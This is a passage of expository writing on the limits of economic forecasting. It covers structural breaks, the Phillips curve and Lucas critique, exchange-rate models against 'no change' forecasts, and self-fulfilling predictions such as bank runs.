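The forecast error from a structural break starts as noise and becomes a failure of structural understanding. In year 4 of the table, nothing in the forecasters' information pointed to the jump, so they could not have avoided the 5.5-point error, just as they could not have predicted an earthquake. The "old average" forecaster makes the same error in year 7, but by then has three years of data showing that inflation is near 7, so the error is a failure to learn.

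After a structural break, economists can usually work out its cause and add it to their models, which makes the past look predictable in hindsight. Hendry's example is the British boom of the late 1980s, which the Treasury failed to forecast. Nigel Lawson, the finance minister at the time, blamed its forecasters for his mistakes. Many economists now think the cause of the boom was financial deregulation, which made it much easier to borrow. A model with a term for deregulation fits those years well, but a forecaster in 1986 had no earlier deregulation from which to estimate the size of that term.

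The problem is worse for forecasts made further in advance. Hendry imagines someone in 1945 trying to forecast how many coal miners Britain would have between 1975 and 1985. The forecaster would have had to foresee the oil crisis, the discovery of oil and gas under the North Sea, and government decisions about the coal industry. These events make sense now, so a critic may conclude that a better economist would have seen them coming. That criticism is unfair for the year of a break but fair for the years after it.

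### Should economists copy weather forecasters?

Weather and economic forecasters have both had large computers since the 1950s, but only weather forecasters have improved much. In 1970, American forecasts of where a hurricane would be in three days were wrong by 518 miles on average. By 2007 to 2011, the average error was 138 miles. The physicist Mark Buchanan, who writes the blog Physics of Finance, thinks economists should learn from this, and quotes the economist Steve Keen in support. On this view, weather models are good because they simulate instability, including how small disturbances feed on themselves and grow into storms. Standard economic models instead assume that the economy returns to a steady path after an outside shock, so they forecast recovery because they assume it. Keen and Buchanan want detailed simulations of how households, firms and banks affect one another, which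 could produce a crash without an outside shock.

The criticism has some support. An and colleagues saw the missed booms and recessions as a sign that standard models can't generate big enough swings, and Hendry's "halfway back" forecasters are the ones Keen has in mind. It is much less certain that adding detail would help. A meteorologist who wants more detail can divide the atmosphere into smaller boxes and apply the same laws of motion in each. An economist who adds a million simulated households needs a rule for how each one spends, borrows and panics, and there is no law to derive it from. Citing the economist Amartya Sen, Hendry notes that people in near-identical situations can choose differently, and that millions of their choices interact. Without known rules, added detail means more numbers to estimate and therefore more learning error.

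Buchanan accepts that the data are also missing. Forecasting a financial crash in this way would need up-to-date figures on what banks and funds own and owe, and regulators would have to compel firms to provide them. Even then, Buchanan expects the models to show that too much borrowing in too few hands has made a crash likely, but not when it will come. When a reader of the blog asked whether markets might be more like an earthquake than a hurricane, which forecasters can watch approaching, Buchanan came close to agreeing.

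Weather forecasters also learn faster than economic forecasters because they get results more often. Makridakis and Bakas note in *Forecasting and Uncertainty* that weather forecasters score every forecast and correct for their errors, which a meteorologist can do several times a day. The United States has had only about a dozen recessions since the Second World War, and its economy has changed since the early ones, with fewer steelworkers and more credit cards.

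Finally, economic forecasts can change the outcomes they predict, whereas forecasts don't alter the weather, as the meteorologist John Mason once remarked in a discussion of Hendry's work. In August 2021 financial markets expected the Bank of England to raise its interest rate by 0.45 points. When inflation rose sharply, the Bank raised the rate by 5.15 points in less than two years, partly in response to its own forecasts. If it had foreseen the surge and acted earlier, inflation would have been lower and the forecast would have looked like a false alarm. Hendry compares this to a driver who has his brakes replaced after a mechanic warns that they are about to fail, then stops safely the next day and complains that nothing was wrong with the old ones.

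Economists could still borrow some habits from weather centres, such as combining many forecasts into an ensemble. The average of many forecasts is hard to beat in economics too, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, uses such averaging in an algorithm it calls Doombot. The algorithm tries a vast number of equations for each country, keeps those that fit well and make economic sense, and averages their estimates of recession risk (OECD, 2025). Averaging makes the estimates more accurate on data that the equations have not seen.

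Forecasters could also publish more than a central figure. Bernanke urged the Bank of England to add selected alternative scenarios to its main forecast. Another option is to state probabilities, as meteorologists do for rain. In early 2008, a forecast of a 30 per cent risk of recession would have informed the public better than a growth forecast of 3 per cent. But it is hard to check whether the 30 per cent is right, because telling it apart from a true risk of 50 per cent takes about 21 such forecasts. A forecaster who issues one every five years would need about a century. Pooling records from many countries helps less than it seems to, because recessions can hit many countries at once, as in 2009.

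## Economic relations that change when people rely on them

Most of the economic forecasts in the previous section were simply predictions of what would happen. Governments also need conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen if they did something new. Foucault's sine law gives exact conditional forecasts for a pendulum, and it holds however many people rely on it. One of the best-known structural predictions by economists was that a relation in their own data would fail once governments tried to use it.

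### The Phillips curve

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips showed that British wages had usually risen faster when unemployment was low. American prices followed a similar pattern in the 1960s. Unemployment fell from 6.7 per cent in 1961 to 3.5 per cent in 1969, while inflation rose from 1.0 to 5.5 per cent. Many economists took this "Phillips curve" to mean that a government could choose lower unemployment if it accepted higher inflation.

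In December 1967 Milton Friedman told the American Economic Association that higher inflation could not keep unemployment down permanently. *The Role of Monetary Policy* (Friedman, 1968) starts from a country with stable prices whose central bank speeds up the growth of money. People spend more, and firms raise their prices before wages catch up, because firms and workers agreed those wages when they expected stable prices. Labour becomes cheaper for firms, so they hire more workers, who accept the jobs because they judge the pay by the old prices. Once workers notice that prices are rising, they demand higher wages, labour stops being cheap and unemployment goes back up. Edmund Phelps reached the same conclusion independently at about the same time.

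Economists usually write the argument as

inflation = expected inflation − a × (unemployment − natural rate)

where a measures how strongly unemployment affects inflation. The natural rate is the level of unemployment that remains when people's expectations about prices are correct. It depends on such things as minimum wages, trade unions and how easily workers hear of vacancies.

Suppose the natural rate is 5 per cent, a is 1, and inflation starts at zero. People expect each period's inflation to match the previous period's. The government holds unemployment at 3 per cent, the target in Friedman's example. An economist who fitted a curve while prices were stable would predict 2 per cent inflation in every period.

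| Period | Expected inflation | Unemployment | Actual inflation | Forecast from the old curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 2 |

The old curve is exactly right in the first period, and the error then grows because people have learned from that period. If the government gives up after period 3 and lets unemployment return to 5 per cent, inflation stays at 6. Friedman wrote that "a rising rate of inflation may reduce unemployment, a high rate will not". Bringing inflation down again takes a period of unemployment above the natural rate. Friedman cited Brazil, where unemployment jumped when the government cut inflation from over 75 per cent a year to about 45. The old expectations still influenced wages, which rose more slowly than before but faster than prices.

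### What the 1970s showed

The American economy soon supplied a test. In four years when unemployment was nearly the same, the official figures were:

| Year | Unemployment (%) | Inflation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| 1971 | 5.9 | 4.4 |
| 1974 | 5.6 | 11.0 |
| 1979 | 5.8 | 11.3 |

*The Essential Milton Friedman* (2022), published by the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank, says Friedman and Phelps "essentially stood alone" in predicting this. But the figures for 1974 and 1979 are weak evidence, because oil prices rose steeply before or during both years. More expensive oil raises other prices and reduces employment at the same time, so it would have moved the economy off the old curve even if Friedman had been wrong. The figure for 1971 is better evidence, because oil was still cheap and inflation was more than three percentage points higher than in 1962, although unemployment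 was slightly higher too.

Friedman also predicted less than people sometimes credit him with. The address implied that the gain in jobs would disappear, not that unemployment would reach 8.5 per cent, as it did in 1975. Friedman offered only a personal judgement on timing, that the first effects of higher inflation would last two to five years and the full adjustment would take perhaps a couple of decades.

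The equation predicted inflation poorly after the 2008 crisis. American unemployment averaged 9.6 per cent in 2010, far above most estimates of the natural rate. If people had still expected inflation to match the previous year's, it should have fallen by several points a year. Instead, it was 1.6 per cent in 2010 and 3.2 per cent in 2011. The usual explanation is that people kept expecting inflation of about 2 per cent, because the Federal Reserve had kept it near that level for years. This fits a footnote in Friedman's address, where he allows for a stable curve in any period when average inflation is stable.

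Economists can reconcile Friedman's version of the Phillips curve with almost any surprise by revising their estimate of expected inflation or the natural rate of unemployment. Neither can be observed directly, and Friedman admitted that economists had no accurate way to estimate the natural rate. Most economists now accept his main claim, that steady inflation does not permanently lower unemployment, and the evidence for it is good. The claim is as definite about the long run as the sine law is about refraction, but it gives no reliable figure for next year.

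### The Lucas critique

The American economist Robert Lucas generalized Friedman's point in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economic models include estimates, based on past data, of how people respond to events, such as how much of a pay rise households spend. But these responses depend on what people expect, and their expectations depend on how the government usually behaves. When the government changes its policy, the responses change too, and the old estimates no longer apply.

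One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy machines. Suppose a machine costs $100 and, using Lucas's rates, interest is 14 per cent and machines lose 15 per cent of their value each year. A firm can work out the cost of a year's use by adding interest to the price and subtracting the machine's value at the end of the year. A permanent credit also lowers the value of used machines, because buyers can get the credit on new ones.

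| Credit | Price plus interest | Value after a year | Cost of a year's use | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $114.00 | $85.00 | $29.00 | – |
| 10%, permanent | $102.60 | $76.50 | $26.10 | $2.90 |
| 10%, this year only | $102.60 | $85.00 | $17.60 | $11.40 |

The temporary credit gives firms about four times as strong a reason to buy now. Lucas calculated that a credit that was typically off for five years and then on for one would have 4.5 times the effect that standard methods implied, partly because firms would hold back in the years without it. Those methods treated every credit as permanent, so their estimates could be badly wrong for the temporary credits governments use to fight recessions.

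Lucas praised the short-term forecasting record of the models of the day, but argued that it was no evidence that they could predict the effects of a new policy. Forecasters kept re-estimating their equations and adjusting them for recent errors, so they could follow a drifting relation without knowing why it drifted. They had caught the start of the inflation of the early 1970s but missed the shift in the Phillips curve that followed.

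The economist John Cochrane's *In Defense of the Hedgehogs* (Cato Unbound, 2011) draws the same distinction. The gap between long-term and short-term interest rates is a good signal of coming recessions, so a forecaster can use it without understanding it. That doesn't mean a government could prevent a recession by forcing the gap to change, which is the mistake the barometer believer made in the first section. Cochrane writes that "forcing the weather forecaster to lie will not produce a sunny weekend". He adds that large structural models are no better than simple correlations at ordinary forecasts, because too many other shocks hit the economy at the same time. He thinks economists are much better at answering "what if" questions about taxes, tariffs or minimum wages, though they are mostly good at predicting the direction of the effect and much less good at predicting its size.

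Lucas's critique does not establish how large the errors will be. If people hardly notice a policy change, the old estimates may stay accurate for years, and some Keynesian economists doubted that shifts of Lucas's kind explained much of what happened in the 1970s. Lucas's remedy was to treat a policy as a rule, such as "cut taxes when unemployment passes 7 per cent", and to estimate how people's responses vary with the rule. This works only for rules that people understand, so Lucas concluded that policymakers must explain their rules to the public if they want to forecast its response. Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon showed that the remedy is open to Lucas's own objection, a problem Grossman discusses in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*. People who know that governments sometimes change their rules will already have allowed for that possibility, so an economist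 can't treat a new rule as wholly unexpected.

### Prices that nobody should be able to forecast

Good theory predicts that forecasts of asset prices will fail. Paul Samuelson made this argument in his 1965 article *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly*.

Suppose a tonne of wheat will be worth $300 at harvest if there is a drought and $200 if there isn't, and traders put the chance of drought at 40 per cent. A contract for a tonne at harvest should then cost 0.4 × 300 + 0.6 × 200 = $240. Next week a new weather forecast will either raise the chance to 60 per cent, which makes the price $260, or lower it to 20 per cent, which makes it $220. These outcomes must be equally likely if 40 per cent is the right figure today, so the expected price next week is also $240. A trader with reason to expect $260 would buy now, and such buying would push up the price until the opportunity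 was gone.

The weather may be fairly predictable, but the price of wheat already reflects whatever traders can predict about it, so only news can move the price. Samuelson's theorem also allows for a steady average gain, since people buy shares only if they expect some return. Apart from that gain, the highest R² that anyone with only public information can achieve in forecasting price changes is close to zero, and a better theory of wheat would not raise it. In contrast, forecasting a storm does not make the storm less predictable.

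Samuelson's argument doesn't by itself support Cochrane's further claim that unpredictable prices are a sign that markets are working well. Properly anticipated prices move unpredictably, but prices that depend on investors' passing moods could too, and a statistician who looked only at price changes might not be able to tell the two kinds apart.

### Exchange rates against "no change"

By the 1970s, economists had several theories of exchange rates, based on differences between countries in money supply, income, interest rates, inflation and trade. Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, tested three of them on the dollar. They fitted each model to monthly data from March 1973, forecast from November 1976 onwards, and re-estimated the model every month with the new data. As in the hindsight tests of the previous section, they gave the models the actual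 later values of all the inputs. They compared the models' forecasts with a forecast that the exchange rate would not change.

| Typical error 12 months ahead (%) | "No change" | The three models |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar/mark | 13.0 | 15.3 to 17.5 |
| Dollar/yen | 18.3 | 20.6 to 21.8 |
| Dollar/pound | 10.0 | 12.3 to 14.8 |
| Dollar against an average of currencies | 8.7 | 9.5 to 10.5 |

These figures come from versions that used price levels in place of money supplies. The original versions didn't beat "no change" either, even though "no change" was itself a poor forecast. Using the true energy prices removed about half of the Bank of England's inflation error for 2022, but using the true inputs here didn't help the models enough to match "no change".

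Poor coefficient estimates from a few years of data were probably not the main reason the models failed. In a companion study, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models*, Meese and Rogoff took the coefficients from theory and earlier research instead, and the models still lost at horizons of less than a year.

Engel, Mark and West, in *Exchange Rate Models Are Not as Bad as You Think* (2007), replied that the test was too strict, because the models imply that exchange rates are hard to forecast. An exchange rate is an asset price, so it depends on what traders expect for years ahead. If traders decide in March that a central bank will be tougher for the next five years, the currency can jump in March even if that year's money supply and income barely change. A forecaster who knew both figures exactly would miss the jump. The reply is a convincing defence of the theories,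 but it makes them harder to test, because nobody directly measures the main influence, traders' expectations.

Newer work has improved the explanations more than the forecasts. Engel and Wu (2024), in *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think*, found that a standard model, with measures of global risk added, fits the dollar's movements well in this century but poorly from the 1970s to the early 1990s. They attribute the improvement to central banks' adoption of inflation targets, which left less room for self-fulfilling expectations. If they are right, a change of policy altered how exchange rates behave, much as Lucas would expect. But the model explains each month's movements with data from the same month, so its good fit doesn't show that it can forecast them. *A Review of Research on the Unstable Relation Between Exchange Rates* (2026) reports that the best predictors keep changing,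 and Kilic, an economist at the Federal Reserve, writes that four decades of research have largely confirmed Meese and Rogoff's findings.

Some apparent successes may come from a weak benchmark. *Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* (2025), from Australia's central bank, shows that last month's average rate is a much worse "no change" forecast than the rate on the month's last day. The average is about two weeks out of date, so a model that beats it may only be using more recent prices.

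In *AI and Exchange Rate Forecasting*, ChatGPT and DeepSeek read economic data releases and rated the strength of each currency. Buying the currencies rated strong and selling those rated weak earned an annual return of more than 0.7 times its volatility. That is a respectable profit, but it depends on which currencies do better than others, so forecasts for any single currency could still have large errors. Researchers also have to make sure that a language model's training data did not include information about the later exchange rates.

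### Forecasts that change the outcome

A social event, unlike an eclipse, may turn out differently because somebody predicted it, as the philosopher Z. A. Jordan noted in *Philosophy and Ideology* (1963). In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton gave the name "self-fulfilling prophecy" to a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts, as when drivers hear that a road will be jammed and stay away. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded from such effects that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible.

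Two articles of 1954 showed that this doesn't follow. Herbert Simon wrote about election forecasts, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, about prices. Suppose that farmers plant more potatoes when they expect a high price, so that

actual price = 12 − 0.5 × expected price

Suppose the price of a crop is 12 minus half the price farmers expect. Without a published forecast, farmers expect last year's price of 10, and the price turns out to be 7. An economist who knows this can correctly forecast 7 in private. If the economist publishes that forecast and farmers believe it, they plant less and the price is 8.5. Publishing 8.5 instead would give a price of 7.75. But a published forecast of 8 gives a price of exactly 8, because 8 is the solution of P = 12 − 0.5P. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

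Grunberg and Modigliani showed that some public forecast will be correct even if people react to it, as long as the outcome stays within limits and varies continuously with the forecast. Suppose the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 100. The outcome can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 100. So if the forecast rises smoothly from 0 to 100 and the outcome never jumps, the two must be equal at some point.

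The proof guarantees that a correct forecast exists. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that, to find it, the forecaster must know how people react and how many of them believe the forecast. If only half the potato farmers believe it and the rest still expect 10, the correct forecast is 7.6, and publishing 8 would lead to a price of 7.5.

The proof also fails when the outcome jumps. A central bank might raise interest rates sharply if its published inflation forecast is above 5 per cent, bringing inflation down to 3 per cent, and otherwise do nothing, letting inflation reach 7 per cent. No forecast it publishes can then be right. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites critics who think that social reactions are so rarely continuous that the 1954 results hardly ever apply. That seems too strong for large groups, since a thousand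 farmers with slightly different thresholds will together respond fairly smoothly. The objection is stronger when one institution or rule decides the outcome.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, got round the jumps by letting the forecaster choose at random. In the example, the bank could toss a coin and publish either 5.00 or 5.01 per cent. Inflation would be 7 per cent after a forecast of 5.00 and 3 per cent after 5.01, so over many years the forecasts would be right on average. Perdomo also proved that a forecaster can find such forecasts by trial and error, without knowing in advance how people react, and that they come closer to being right on average as the number of cases grows. But each forecast in the example misses by about two points, and the forecasts' R² is about 0. Perdomo acknowledges that forecasts can pass every test of this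 kind and explain none of the variation. The method also assumes that people go on reacting in the same way, which is doubtful once they notice how the forecaster works.

Bank runs have the opposite problem, because more than one forecast can be correct. A bank lends out most of its deposits, so it can't repay everyone at once. Suppose 5 per cent of depositors need their money for ordinary reasons, and the rest will withdraw only if they expect more than 30 per cent of the others to. A trusted forecaster could then announce either that 5 per cent will withdraw or that everyone will, and be right both times, because depositors would act on the forecast. Complete knowledge of the bank's accounts would not show which will happen. Cochrane notes that nobody can even foresee a run on a particular day, since anyone who knew it was coming tomorrow would withdraw today.

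The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum argued that natural science has self-defeating predictions too. His example was a gun's fire-control system, which predicts that a shot will miss and then corrects the aim. The machine obeys only physical laws, but unlike a planet or a storm, it acts on its own forecasts because people built it to.

Governments have dealt with bank runs mainly by changing the banking system. When the state guarantees deposits, insured depositors gain nothing by withdrawing first, so a rumour of a run no longer gives them a reason to join it. Runs by insured depositors are rare, although economists are no better at predicting when a rumour will start. Uninsured depositors still have a reason to run. In March 2023 customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California, where more than nine tenths of deposits were above the insured limit, tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day.
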